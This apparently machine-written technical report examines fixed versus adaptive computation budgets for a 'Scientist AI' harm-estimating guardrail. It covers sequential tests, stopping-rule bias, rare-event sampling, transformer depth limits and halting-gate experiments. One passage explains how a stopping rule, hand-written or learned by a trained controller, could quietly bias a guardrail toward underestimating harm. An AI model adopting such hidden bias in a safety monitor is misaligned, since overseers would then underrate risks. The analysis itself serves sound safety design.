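*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, by Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, gives a more general argument for making such decisions at design time. A chess program that worked out the perfect move every time would lose every game on the clock. Russell and Subramanian therefore ask which program earns the most when it runs on a particular machine, with all its delays counted. Let *G* be the set of programs that the machine can run, and *R*(*g*) the reward that program *g* earns there on average over the situations it may meet. The bounded-optimal program is

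$$g^{*}=\arg\max_{g\in G}R(g).$$

The designer does the optimising, and the winning program need not reason about its own computation.

In their model, a program is a sequence of decision procedures, each with a running time and an expected quality. If the deadline is known, the best program runs only the highest-quality procedure that can finish in time. Suppose three procedures have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and need 2, 5 and 7 seconds. With a deadline of 6 seconds, the machine should run only the second. If there is no deadline but each second reduces the program's value by a fixed amount *c*, the best program again runs a single procedure, the one with the highest quality minus *c* times its running time. Neither program contains a controller, because the designer has already made the metalevel decision.

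An uncertain deadline changes this. Russell and Subramanian simulated a mail-sorting machine that has to read each address before the next letter arrives, without knowing when that will be. The machine does better if it runs a quick neural network first and slower, more accurate ones afterwards, because it then has some answer ready when the next letter comes. At about six letters a minute, the best sequence did about 7% better than the best single network, and its advantage grew as arrival times became more variable. The order of the networks is still fixed in advance.

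The theorems support fixed budgets less than they appear to. Each procedure has one quality figure, averaged over all inputs, so the model leaves out the main reason for adaptive computation: some addresses are easier to read than others. The theorems also don't depend on what happens inside a procedure. They would still hold if a network that always takes five seconds used that time quite differently on neat and untidy handwriting. Bounded optimality shows that the best program may not need an explicit controller, but the program could still have a hidden one.

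### A stopping rule that halves the work

The inefficiency of fixing the number of observations in advance is easiest to calculate in a problem that *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) made famous. Suppose a system receives noisy readings from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The mean is either 0 or 1, and the system must decide which, with a 5% chance of error in each case.

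If the number of readings *n* is fixed, the best method is to average them and choose 1 if the average is above 0.5. The average has a standard deviation of 1/√*n*, so the chance of error is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds √*n*/2. For this to be 5%, √*n*/2 must be 1.645, which gives *n* = 10.8, so the system needs 11 readings.

Wald's test instead keeps a running total of the evidence:

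1. For each reading *x*, add *x* − 0.5 to the total. This is the logarithm of how much likelier the reading is under a mean of 1 than under a mean of 0.
2. Stop and choose 1 if the total reaches ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. Stop and choose 0 if it falls to −2.94.
3. Otherwise take another reading.

If the true mean is 1, the total rises by 0.5 per reading on average. It ends at +2.94 in 95% of cases and at −2.94 in the other 5%, for an average of 2.65. The expected number of readings is therefore 2.65/0.5 = 5.3, about half the fixed number. By symmetry, the expected number is the same if the true mean is 0.

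The calculation ignores overshoot. Readings arrive one at a time, so the total usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. The test therefore takes somewhat more than 5.3 readings and makes somewhat fewer errors than planned. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) explains that, in general, Wald's simple thresholds guarantee only that the two error rates together do not exceed their intended sum. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that with exact thresholds, the test needs no more observations on average than any other test with error rates as low.

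Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated the saving for other error rates, using a continuous version of the problem that has no overshoot. The saving is 41% when both error rates are 20%, 51% when they are 5% and 64% when they are 0.1%. When the two error rates are equal, the saving is always between 36% and 75%, but even a 70% saving requires an error rate of about two in ten million.

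The saving comes from stopping early when the first readings are, by chance, decisive, which a fixed count doesn't allow. Every query in this problem is equally hard, so none of the saving comes from easy queries. A system whose queries also differ in difficulty could save more.

A guardrail would need very unequal error rates, because missing a harm is much worse than a false alarm. Suppose a mean of 1 indicates harm, and the designers accept one missed harm in a million and false alarms on 5% of harmless queries. A fixed test then needs about 41 readings. Wald's test needs about 6 on harmful queries and 26 on harmless ones. Nearly all queries will be harmless, so Wald's test reduces the total number of readings by about 37%. Doerks and colleagues show that with more extreme differences between the error rates, the reduction in the slower case can shrink to almost nothing.

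Wald's test can also be slower than a fixed one if neither hypothesis is true. With errors of 0.1% and a true mean of 0.5, the total takes about 48 readings on average to reach a threshold, while a fixed test takes 38. A designer would need a cap to keep the system from spending the most time on queries where neither answer is right.

Wald's test is a strong result in favor of hand-coded over learned allocation. Its rule takes two lines of code, and Wald and Wolfowitz proved it optimal, so no trained controller could do better on this problem. But the proof depends on knowing exactly how readings are distributed under each hypothesis. Designers rarely know this about a neural network's samples, so a trained controller could still have an advantage in practice.

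### When one sample is enough

Wald held the error rate constant and asked how few observations would achieve it. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, instead let the error rate vary and weighed accuracy against time. They reached nearly the opposite conclusion about fixed budgets. They wanted to explain why people often seem to decide after imagining only one or two possibilities, when Bayesian statisticians use hundreds or thousands of samples.

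In the basic model, an agent chooses between two actions. It draws *k* samples from the posterior, each of which favours one action, and follows the majority. If the better action's probability of being right is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 100%, an agent that knew this probability would be right 75% of the time, and one that guessed would be right 50% of the time. One sample gives 66.7%, which is two-thirds of the possible improvement over guessing. Three samples give 70% and five give 71.4%.

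Suppose a right choice earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, drawing a sample takes one unit of time, and acting takes five. An agent that decides after one sample earns an average of 0.33 every six units, or 0.056 per unit. An agent that decides after three earns 0.40 every eight units, or 0.050 per unit. The first agent makes more mistakes but earns more per unit of time. Vul and colleagues found that a single sample is best whenever an action takes less than about ten times as long as a sample.

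They also tried Wald's rule in this setting. With the best threshold, it used almost the same number of samples as the best fixed count and earned only slightly more, mainly when each sample used few resources. This makes sense because a system that needs only one or two samples has almost nothing to gain from stopping early. For a service that answers many low-stakes questions, a small fixed budget may be close to ideal.

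The result does not carry over easily to the Scientist AI, because it concerns choices, and making a choice takes much less information than estimating a probability. A single yes/no sample may be enough to pick the better action, but a system that reported that sample as a probability could only answer 0 or 1. Vul and colleagues also assume exact, independent samples from the posterior, and they note that producing even one may take a long calculation. An Explainer that keeps proposing versions of the same mechanism supplies much less information per sample than independent samples would.

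Their model also gives every decision the same stakes, but stakes usually vary outside the laboratory. In data from 25 published experiments, they found that people seemed to use more samples when more money depended on the choice, with a correlation of 0.61.

### Restarting with twice the time

Some programs cannot just stop when a stopping rule is met. A contract algorithm must be given its running time in advance, and may return nothing meaningful if it stops sooner. An interruptible algorithm can stop at any moment and return its best answer so far. A sampling loop is interruptible, since the average is available after every round. An ordinary network of fixed depth is closer to a contract algorithm, because only its last layer is trained to produce an answer.

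*Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (2020) notes that contract algorithms typically use simpler data structures and are often easier to implement and maintain. Any contract algorithm can also be made interruptible by running it repeatedly, with a longer contract each time. According to *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024), Russell and Zilberstein introduced this method in 1991.

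Suppose the runs last 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on units of time, and an interruption comes at time *t*, after at least one run has finished. Call the length of the longest finished run $2^i$. The next run, of length $2^{i+1}$, cannot have finished yet, and it would have ended at time $2^{i+2}-1$. So

$$t < 2^{i+2}-1 < 4\times 2^i,$$

and the finished run is longer than *t*/4. A system that had known the deadline could have used all of *t* for a single run. Not knowing it costs at most a factor of four.

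Doubling is the best growth rate. If each run is *r* times as long as the last, the worst-case factor approaches *r*²/(*r* − 1), which is 4 for *r* = 2 and 4.5 for *r* = 1.5 or *r* = 3. *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018) cites a later proof that no schedule, even one whose growth rate varies, has a worst-case factor below 4 for one problem on one processor.

Almost the same arithmetic applies when the query's difficulty is unknown. If a question needs a run of length *L* and each run is twice as long as the last, the first run that is long enough is shorter than 2*L*, and all the runs up to and including it total less than 4*L*. A hand-coded loop can therefore handle questions of any difficulty with at most four times the ideal amount of compute, as long as something can recognise a good enough answer.

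*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* uses the same doubling schedule to build a universal program which, on a machine about four times faster, does at least as well as the best program for any particular deadline. This program also needs a stopping signal, either that the deadline has arrived or that the result has reached a target quality set by the designer. If delay instead lowers the value of the result, the best time to stop depends on how much value is lost, which the doubling schedule doesn't take into account.

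In the Scientist AI, the factor of four applies only to parts that must start over, such as an Explainer that has to produce a chain of statements of a set length. It doesn't apply to the scaffold, which can keep its earlier samples when it takes more.

### How stopping early distorts a probability

A system that reports probabilities has an additional problem with stopping rules. Imagine estimating how often a fair coin lands heads. If the first toss is heads, the system stops and reports 1. If it is tails, the system tosses once more and reports the average of the two tosses. Half the time it reports 1, a quarter of the time it reports 0.5, and a quarter of the time it reports 0. The expected report is

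$$0.5\times 1+0.25\times 0.5+0.25\times 0=0.625,$$

although the true probability is 0.5. The rule accepts a high result at once but gives a low one a chance to improve. Repeating the whole procedure a million times and averaging the reports would still give 0.625.

A guardrail with a similar rule would be biased toward underestimating harm. Suppose it stops if the first yes/no sample indicates no harm, and otherwise averages two samples. If the true probability of harm is 0.10, it will report 0.055 on average. A designer might write this rule to avoid wasting time on queries that look safe. A trained controller with a penalty for each sample could learn a similar rule, which would be harder to spot.

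A fixed count avoids this bias, which is an advantage over both hand-coded and learned stopping. The scaffold can also adapt the count without biasing the average. For example, it can use a few extra samples as a pilot to decide how many more to take, then discard them and average only the new ones.

It can also replace the raw average with a Bayesian estimate. If every possible bias of the coin was equally likely beforehand, the estimate after *s* heads in *n* tosses is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which Hay and colleagues use in their sampling model. The three possible reports are then 2/3, 1/2 and 1/4, and their average for a fair coin is 0.52. Over many coins with different biases, these estimates are calibrated under any stopping rule, because Bayes' rule uses only the observed tosses, not the reason they ended. This calibration depends on how well the prior matches the actual distribution of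 biases.

### Rare events

Fixed counts do badly when the system has to estimate a small probability from yes/no samples. With *n* samples and a true probability *p*, the standard error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

Suppose a system estimates the probability *p* of an event from the fraction of *n* independent samples in which it occurs. For the standard error to be 10% of *p*, *n* must be (1 − *p*)/(0.01*p*). If *p* is 0.001, that is 99,900 samples. With eight samples, the estimate would be exactly zero more than 99% of the time, and with a thousand it would still be zero 37% of the time.

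Vul and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their argument. They give the example of Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers, where an agent that imagines a single outcome will probably imagine surviving. A guardrail against catastrophes has the same problem, but the outcomes it guards against are much less likely.

An adaptive stopping rule does not necessarily help. A rule such as "sample until the standard error is below 0.05" would fail here, because a run of identical "no" samples has no measured spread and sampling would stop almost at once. A better rule is to continue until the event has happened 100 times. This gives a precision of about 10% for any small probability and takes about 1,000 samples when *p* is 0.1 and 100,000 when *p* is 0.001. Common events then need far fewer samples than before, but rare ones need just as many.

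Averaging probabilities instead of yes-or-no outcomes can greatly reduce the number of rounds needed, because a probability carries more information. Each round of the Scientist AI's averaged route returns a probability. If half the rounds return 0.0005 and half return 0.0015, the standard deviation is 0.0005, and 25 rounds are enough to estimate the average of 0.001 to within 10%.

The improvement depends on how the risk is distributed. Suppose harm is possible in only one scenario, which has a probability of 1 in 100, and the chance of harm in that scenario is 0.1. The overall risk is again 0.001, but nearly all rounds return zero, so the system needs about 9,900 rounds. If harm is certain in a scenario with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and impossible otherwise, averaging probabilities has no advantage, and the system again needs about 100,000 rounds.

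Vul and colleagues suggest sampling high-stakes scenarios more often than their probabilities would justify. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* develops the related idea that people's tendency to overweight extreme events might be a rational use of limited time. A system that oversamples high-stakes scenarios must then give each of them less weight, or its reports will exaggerate the risk.

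For rare harms, the choice of computation can matter far more than the number of samples, because the Predictor can sometimes avoid sampling altogether. In the 1-in-100 example, it could estimate the probability of the scenario (0.01) and the chance of harm within it (0.1), then multiply the two. This would take two queries instead of 9,900 rounds, provided that the Explainer proposes the right scenario and the Predictor's network can work out both probabilities. If a single forward pass cannot do the calculation, drawing more samples will not make up for it.

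## What a network of fixed depth cannot compute

Whether a calculation fits into one forward pass depends on how many of its steps must be done one after another.

One person given a list of 1,024 shuffles of five cups in a row can find the final order by applying the shuffles one after another, which takes 1,024 steps. A large team can be much faster because any two consecutive shuffles amount to a single shuffle. 512 people can each merge one neighbouring pair at the same time, 256 people can merge the results, and after ten rounds only one shuffle is left. Nobody knows how a team of reasonable size could finish in a fixed number of rounds, however long the list is. Questions that depend only on counts are easier. For example, a device that reads the whole list at once can count in one step the shuffles that left the middle cup in place.

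Mathematicians call these rearrangements permutations. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) compares composing them to understanding "the child of the enemy of Ann", where "the enemy of" and "the child of" each lead from one person to another.

### Constant-depth threshold circuits

Complexity theorists model parallel computation with circuits of simple gates. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. One circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists consider a family with one circuit for each length *n*. The class TC⁰ (T for threshold) contains the problems that a family can solve under three conditions:

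- The depth is the same for every *n*.
- The size grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.
- The gates compute AND, OR, NOT or majority, and each can read any number of inputs. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count.

These circuits can multiply and divide long numbers, sort a list, and tell whether the number of ones in a string is odd. Without majority gates the class shrinks to AC⁰, whose circuits provably cannot do the last of these. A third class, NC¹, lets the depth grow with the logarithm of *n* but allows each gate only two inputs. NC¹ circuits can compose permutations by merging neighbours, as the team did. According to *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021), AC⁰ is strictly smaller than TC⁰, and NC¹ contains all of TC⁰. It is not known whether NC¹ contains anything more.

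The transformer is the type of network behind nearly all language models. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that TC⁰ circuits can compute anything a transformer computes in one forward pass. The result assumes a fixed number of layers, a text no longer than some fixed power of *n*, and numbers whose bit length is proportional to log *n*. Each layer takes weighted averages over the positions in the text and then does the same small calculation at every position. These steps require adding, multiplying and dividing many short numbers, which threshold circuits can do at constant depth. A fixed stack of layers therefore also needs only constant depth. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) starts from this result.

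The result does not depend heavily on the assumption about precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends it to precision far beyond anything practical. If precision stays fixed as the input grows, a network can compute only functions in AC⁰, so it can barely beat chance at telling whether a long random string of bits has an odd number of ones.

The theorem applies when inputs grow longer while the network stays the same. It does not limit what a network can compute at any single input length, because a large enough circuit can store every answer in a table.

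### The conjectures, and whether they survived the autumn of 2026

Proving that a network of fixed depth cannot perform a task also requires showing that the task lies outside TC⁰, which for most interesting tasks takes an unproved conjecture. Composing permutations of five items lies outside TC⁰ exactly if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Deciding whether two points in a graph with two-way links are connected lies outside TC⁰ if TC⁰ does not contain L, the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory. *Let Me Think!* (2025) relies on this second conjecture. For one-way links, a still weaker assumption is enough, namely that TC⁰ does not contain NL, the version of L in which the machine may guess. Because NL contains L, which contains NC¹, the conjecture about permutations is the strongest and implies the other two.

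He and colleagues use a slightly stronger form of it, in which constant-depth circuits fail at every sufficiently large length. From this they derive that the failure is almost total. Their test uses the 60 even permutations of five items, so a guess is right one time in 60, and on long random lists no constant-depth circuit does more than negligibly better. The proof disguises any given list $g_1,\dots,g_n$ as a random one. It draws random permutations $h_0,\dots,h_n$ and replaces each $g_i$ with

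$$h_{i-1}^{-1}\,g_i\,h_i.$$

The neighbouring *h*'s cancel in the product, leaving $h_0^{-1}(g_1\cdots g_n)h_n$, from which the answer is easy to recover. A circuit with even a small advantage on random lists could therefore solve any list by answering many disguised copies of it and combining the answers.

Conjectures of this kind became less secure in October 2026, when OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. Many other hardness results depended on the hypothesis. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out that the new algorithm is still far from making 3-SAT easy and gives nothing new for some other hard problems. The limits on transformers did not depend on the hypothesis. Composing permutations is easy, and the only question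 is whether it can be done at constant depth. The refutation may even help here, because earlier theorems derive new limits on threshold circuits from faster algorithms for satisfiability, though those limits concern functions much harder than composing permutations.

The new lower bounds that followed in November do not settle the question either. Anthropic and OpenAI both proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, but according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), this still provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. OpenAI's lower bound for matrix multiplication holds for arithmetic circuits, but Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) notes that no such bound exists for circuits that work on bits, as TC⁰ and NC¹ circuits do.

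So the three conjectures remain neither proved nor refuted. Experts' confidence in related conjectures has changed little. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the October refutation and raised it to 96% after VP ≠ VNP. He thinks a proof of P ≠ NP could come at any time, while Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), sees no good approach to one. Such a proof would change little for transformers, because TC⁰ and NC¹ both lie inside P and could still be equal.

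### What each extra resource adds

| Resource | Layers that run one after another | What it makes possible in theory |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through *L* layers | *L* | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| The same pass with filler tokens | *L* | Every problem in TC⁰, but no others |
| Loops that grow with log *n*, with filler tokens | About log *n* | Every problem in NL, including composing permutations |
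| Loops that grow with *n* | About *n* | *n* dependent steps, if each fits into one loop |
| *T* tokens of written reasoning | Up to *L* × *T* | With enough tokens, anything an ordinary computer can do in polynomial time |

Filler tokens carry no content, but each gives the network another position at which to compute, which adds width but no serial steps. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) shows that a transformer of fixed depth with enough filler can solve every problem in TC⁰, so filler helps a network reach that limit but not pass it. Drawing a fixed number of samples doesn't get a network past the limit either. He et al. prove that any procedure that runs a transformer a constant number of times is a constant-depth circuit, even if each run reads the results of the earlier ones.

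Logarithmic loops are the cheapest way past the limit. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, show how such a network can decide whether one point in a graph is reachable from another. It stores a yes or no for each pair of points, starting with the direct links. In each round it checks every possible stop in between, and marks a pair as connected if the first point reaches the stop and the stop reaches the second point. The longest path it can recognise doubles with every round. For *n* points, the construction needs

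$$18+2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$$

layers, which is 38 for a thousand points and 58 for a million. However, the network also needs a position for each combination of two points and a stop, which means a billion positions for a thousand points. The construction is an existence proof and a poor recipe. It also assumes attention that can look both forwards and backwards, whereas most language models only look back.

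Logarithmic depth is probably also necessary. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) relates transformers to clusters of machines that exchange messages in rounds. For graphs with few links, every known method for such clusters needs about log *n* rounds, and many researchers conjecture that none can do better.

Some calculations seem to need far more than logarithmic depth. The time-lock puzzles behind the impossibility result for fast filters require repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder. Each squaring fits into constant depth, since threshold circuits can multiply and divide. But nobody knows how to merge many squarings into a few rounds, the way the team merged shuffles. A looped network would need roughly one loop per squaring.

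Because each token of written reasoning can build on the ones before it, a 60-layer model that writes 500 tokens can run up to 30,000 layers in sequence. A token passes on much less information than a loop, which passes on the network's whole internal state. He and colleagues prove three theorems about written reasoning that hold for every transformer that meets the assumptions above, however it was trained. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that a constant-depth circuit can reach on it.

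- Necessity: replacing the reasoning with filler, or with anything else that ignores its content, reduces the accuracy to the ceiling or below.
- Depth: no constant-depth computation can closely imitate the reasoning of a model that beats the ceiling. If the model is right 90% of the time and the ceiling is 10%, the two distributions of reasoning must differ by at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.
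- Locality: once the reasoning is finished, a constant-depth circuit can read the answer from it as accurately as the model does.

The second theorem implies that training cannot compress the reasoning for such a task into a few tokens. A controller penalized for every token could remove redundant steps, but removing more than those would reduce accuracy.

The theorems do not depend on the conjectures, but knowing where the limit lies usually requires one. He and his colleagues ran a test on the 60 permutations, using four-layer transformers trained to write out the running result. The transformers were right every time on lists of up to 128 permutations. When filler, random tokens or a fixed template replaced the reasoning, their accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, compared with 1.7% for guessing.

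Networks can also learn to do much less than they could in theory. For another group of permutations, constant-depth circuits can find the answer every time, but the networks trained without written reasoning reached only 25% accuracy on long lists because they did not learn the method. Networks that wrote down only every second running result, or fewer, did no better than guessing. The theorems do not explain this failure, since a constant-depth network can easily multiply two permutations per token.

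### Growing depth without a trained controller

These results show that serial computation has to grow with the size of some problems, but not that a trained component has to decide how much to use. In the graph example, ordinary code could count the points, evaluate 18 + 2⌈log₂ *n*⌉ and run the loops accordingly. The amount of computation would then depend on the input through a formula that anyone can check, without learned allocation.

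A trained controller does not remove the limit either. Suppose a looped network has a halting gate, a trained component that determines when to stop, and the gate can stop the network after any number of loops from one to eight. The network still has constant depth because its maximum is fixed at eight loops, and it cannot compute anything that a network that always runs eight loops could not. The limit disappears only if the maximum grows with the size of the input.

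A schedule based on length treats all inputs of the same length alike. With a thousand points, it always runs ten rounds, even if the two points are neighbours and all ten rounds, or 20 of the 38 layers, are wasted. A linear schedule can waste far more. A hand-coded rule can often reduce the waste by stopping after a round that marks no new pair as connected. No later round would mark one either, so stopping there doesn't reduce accuracy.

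Length can also be a poor guide to difficulty. "Square 3 a million times and give the remainder after division by *N*" is a short request, and asking for ten million squarings makes it only slightly longer. Code could read the number of squarings from this request, but most questions in ordinary language don't include such a number. A trained estimator might do better on those, but that has to be tested. It cannot always be right, because Turing proved that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever finish. Without a good estimate, a designer can still restart with twice as many loops each time.

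### How many internal choices fit into one pass

Fixed depth also limits how much a network can control its own computation within a pass. Suppose that some layers select a calculation, later layers carry it out, and the result determines what the network selects next. Information moves up one layer at a time, so each round takes at least one layer. A network with *L* layers can therefore complete at most about *L* successive rounds. If selecting and calculating take a layer each, it can complete half as many, or perhaps 30 for a 60-layer Predictor.

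With just two options per round, 30 rounds can distinguish about a billion sequences of choices, and the network can evaluate many options in parallel in each round. So a fixed depth limits internal search but still allows a substantial amount of it.

The limit applies only to rounds that must run in sequence, and a network can sometimes compute a long chain of choices in few such rounds. Suppose an internal process is always in one of five states, and each choice depends on the current state and on part of the input. For each choice, the network can work out in advance a small table of where it would lead from each of the five states. It can then merge these tables in pairs, like the shuffles of the cups, and obtain the result of 1,024 choices in ten rounds. This stops working when there are too many possible states for the tables to fit.

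Trained networks seem to exploit such shortcuts to some extent. When He and colleagues trained networks without written reasoning and gave them the correct running result at every position during training, two layers could follow about 8 permutations, four layers about 30 and eight layers about 110. This is many more than one per layer, but the number grows only roughly fourfold with each doubling of depth, much more slowly than merging in pairs would allow.

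A designer who wants to limit internal search should therefore count the longest sequence of dependent computations in the whole system, not just the layers in one pass. In the Scientist AI, sampling eight sets of latent statements independently does not lengthen that sequence. If the Explainer instead generates a single set of eight statements, each conditioned on the ones before it, the sequence becomes at least eight times as long. If it generates them token by token, most of the system's capacity for serial computation is in the Explainer, even if the Predictor's depth is fixed.

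This division of work helps a Predictor of fixed depth, because checking a long calculation can take much less depth than producing it. He and colleagues note that a single pass can check a chain of reasoning in which each step follows directly from the input and a few earlier steps. The network checks all the steps in parallel and then confirms that every check succeeded. If the chain skips a stretch that needs serial work, a single pass cannot check that stretch, and the Predictor can at best give a probability that reflects its uncertainty. For the final order of the shuffled items, that probability would be 1 in 60 for every possible answer.

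## Experiments on depth: fixed, hand-coded and learned stopping

A looped network runs the same block of layers repeatedly and can produce an answer after any loop, which makes it a good test bed for comparing fixed depth, hand-coded stopping rules and trained gates.

Extra loops help, but less and less. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* covers language models that loop a four-layer block between 1 and 12 times. According to *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025), accuracy follows

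$$\text{accuracy}=\alpha\log D+\beta,$$

where *D* is the total number of layers run and α and β are constants for each group of tasks. Going from 6 loops to 12 therefore adds about as much accuracy as going from one to two, for six times the extra computation. This curve is an average, though, and some inputs may need every loop.

### How a halting gate works

Let $h_t$ be the network's internal state after loop *t*, and *T* the maximum number of loops. A halting gate is usually a single linear layer that turns the state into a number between 0 and 1,

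$$\lambda_t=\sigma(w\cdot h_t+b),$$

where training sets *w* and *b*, and σ squeezes any number into that range. The result is the probability of stopping after loop *t*, given that the network has got that far. The probability of stopping at exactly loop *t* is then

$$p_t=\lambda_t\prod_{j<t}(1-\lambda_j)\ \text{ for } t<T,\qquad p_T=\prod_{j<T}(1-\lambda_j),$$

so the last loop gets whatever probability is left.

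Suppose *T* is 4 and the gate outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 after the first three loops. The exit probabilities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, with an average of 2.4 loops. The usual rule at run time adds up the exit probabilities loop by loop and stops once the total reaches a threshold. A threshold of 0.5 stops this input after two loops, and a threshold of 0.9 runs all four. Even learned stopping therefore normally has a threshold that someone sets by hand.

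Many recent designs train the gate and the network together on the loss

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}p_t\,\ell_t+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the error of the answer after loop *t*. The designers pick π, a preferred distribution over loops, and the KL term grows as *p* moves away from it. A π that favours early loops works as a penalty on computation. Because $p_t$ multiplies $\ell_t$, the gate also controls how much training each loop gets. A loop with a low exit probability gets little training, so its answers stay poor, and training then pushes its exit probability down further.

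### Early gates and how they collapse

Alex Graves introduced trained halting in 2016 as Adaptive Computation Time (ACT). ACT stops when the halting probabilities sum to nearly 1, then returns a weighted average of the states so far. During training, it adds a penalty for every loop. PonderNet, from 2021, scores each loop's answer separately, as in the formula above. Its π is a geometric distribution that favours early loops. At run time, PonderNet draws the stopping loop at random from *p*.

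ACT can easily settle on the same depth for every input. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, trained a 140-million-parameter language model with ACT at seven penalty strengths. With the two weakest penalties, practically every token ran all eight loops, and with the three strongest, tokens stopped after one or two. Depth varied noticeably only at the other two settings, and even there the gate saved at most about 1.5 loops before a network without a gate matched its performance at the same depth.

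Sapunov (2026), in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, traced another failure to the gate's starting value. The network has 3.2 million parameters and solves extremely hard sudokus in up to 18 loops. An untrained gate normally outputs about 0.5, so the network stops after two loops, which is too early to solve any puzzle or learn to use more loops. Only 4 of 13 training runs overcame this problem. Graves had recommended a starting value of about 0.73, which makes the network stop even sooner. Sapunov started the gate near 0.05 instead, so that training began with every puzzle run at full depth. Training then succeeded with every random seed if the network had 8 to 32 memory tokens, which are extra positions for scratch work.

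### A controlled comparison on arithmetic

Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, compared all three methods on a task with a clear measure of difficulty. Their networks evaluated arithmetic expressions with up to ten operations, modulo 23 (keeping only the remainder after division by 23). The input did not include the number of operations, so the networks had to infer how hard each expression was. Every network had four layers and at most six loops. Popescu and colleagues used separate sets of 50,000 expressions for training, choosing thresholds and final testing, and ran the main comparison with three random seeds.

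Popescu and colleagues trained some networks jointly with a gate, using the loss above. The others had no gate, and each loop had a fixed weight in the loss. One version weighted all six loops equally. Another gave more weight to early loops, with 30% on the first, 21% on the second, and so on down to 7% on the fifth, and the remaining 17% on the sixth. To stop the networks without a gate early, they used a hand-coded confidence rule, which stops when the gap between the two highest answer scores passes a threshold.

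| Preferred loops in training | Stopping method | Average loops for 95% accuracy | For 98% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Fixed depth | 2.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Early | Hand-coded confidence rule | 1.38 | 1.50 | 1.55 |
| Early | Linear gate | 2.80 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Early | Two-layer gate | 3.58 | Not reached | Not reached |
| None | Fixed depth | 4.50 | 6.00 | Not reached |
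| None | Hand-coded confidence rule | 2.19 | 2.66 | Not reached |
| None | Linear gate | 4.49 | 4.49 | Not reached |
| None | Two-layer gate | 4.30 | Not reached | Not reached |

When early loops were favoured, the hand-coded rule needed an average of 1.38 loops to reach 95% accuracy, a little over half as many as fixed depth. Both gates needed more loops than fixed depth, even though Popescu and colleagues gave them an advantage by choosing the best value of β for each gate while using the same confidence rule throughout.

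The fixed-depth figure of 2.50 is probably missing one of the three seeds. Each seed should give a whole number of loops, and three whole numbers cannot average 2.5. The reported spread of 0.71 matches what two seeds, at 2 and 3 loops, would give. The confidence rule would still be well ahead if the true figure were 2.

To find out why the gates did badly, Popescu and colleagues made every network answer after each loop, ignoring its stopping method. The gates had sensibly learned to put more probability on late loops for harder expressions. But joint training had often made the early loops' answers less accurate, so the gates had worse states to select from.

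They then froze the trained networks and fitted new gates on top, so training the gates could not change the network's answers. On a network trained with fixed loss weights, the new gates nearly matched the accuracy of the last loop at a much lower average depth. On a network trained jointly with a gate, new gates did no better than the original one. The weakness seems to come from training the gate and the network together rather than from learned stopping. But the confidence rules did about as well as the new gates, so there was little reason to train a gate for this task.

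The Scientist AI safety case requires a similar separation so that a penalty on computation doesn't distort the Predictor's probabilities. In this experiment, the separation also improved accuracy.

The confidence rule worked well because confidence tracked difficulty almost perfectly. After each loop, the networks without a gate had lower confidence on longer expressions, even those with more than ten operations, which were absent from training. This is encouraging for a guardrail, which should compute for longer on unfamiliar queries. Modular arithmetic is a favourable case, though, because the networks could learn to solve nearly every expression and seldom gave wrong answers with high confidence.

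A second task was to tell whether a string of up to 40 bits contains an odd number of ones. All methods reached about 99% accuracy. The best confidence rules needed about 1.3 loops, the linear gates 1.4 to 1.8, and the two-layer gates about 2.3.

Stopping early reduced running time by less than it reduced the number of loops. On the arithmetic task, a confidence rule cut the average from 6 loops to 1.26 without losing accuracy, but the network ran only 1.36 times as fast because other parts of the program also take time. With a rule that stops the network once its internal state stops changing, the average was 5.8 loops, and checking for this made the program slower than never stopping early.

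### Ouro: a gate in a language model

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained gates at a much larger scale. Their Ouro models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, run up to four loops and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens of text. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the paper, but Ouro is not part of the Scientist AI.

Zhu and colleagues trained the gate in two stages. In the first, they trained it together with the network, using a π that weights all loops equally. They explain that without this term, the exit probabilities collapse onto the last loop, because deeper loops start out slightly better, get more weight, and then improve further from the extra training.

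In the second stage they froze the network and trained only the gate. If a loop lowers a token's loss by *I*, with *I* set to zero when the loss rises, the gate's target probability of continuing is

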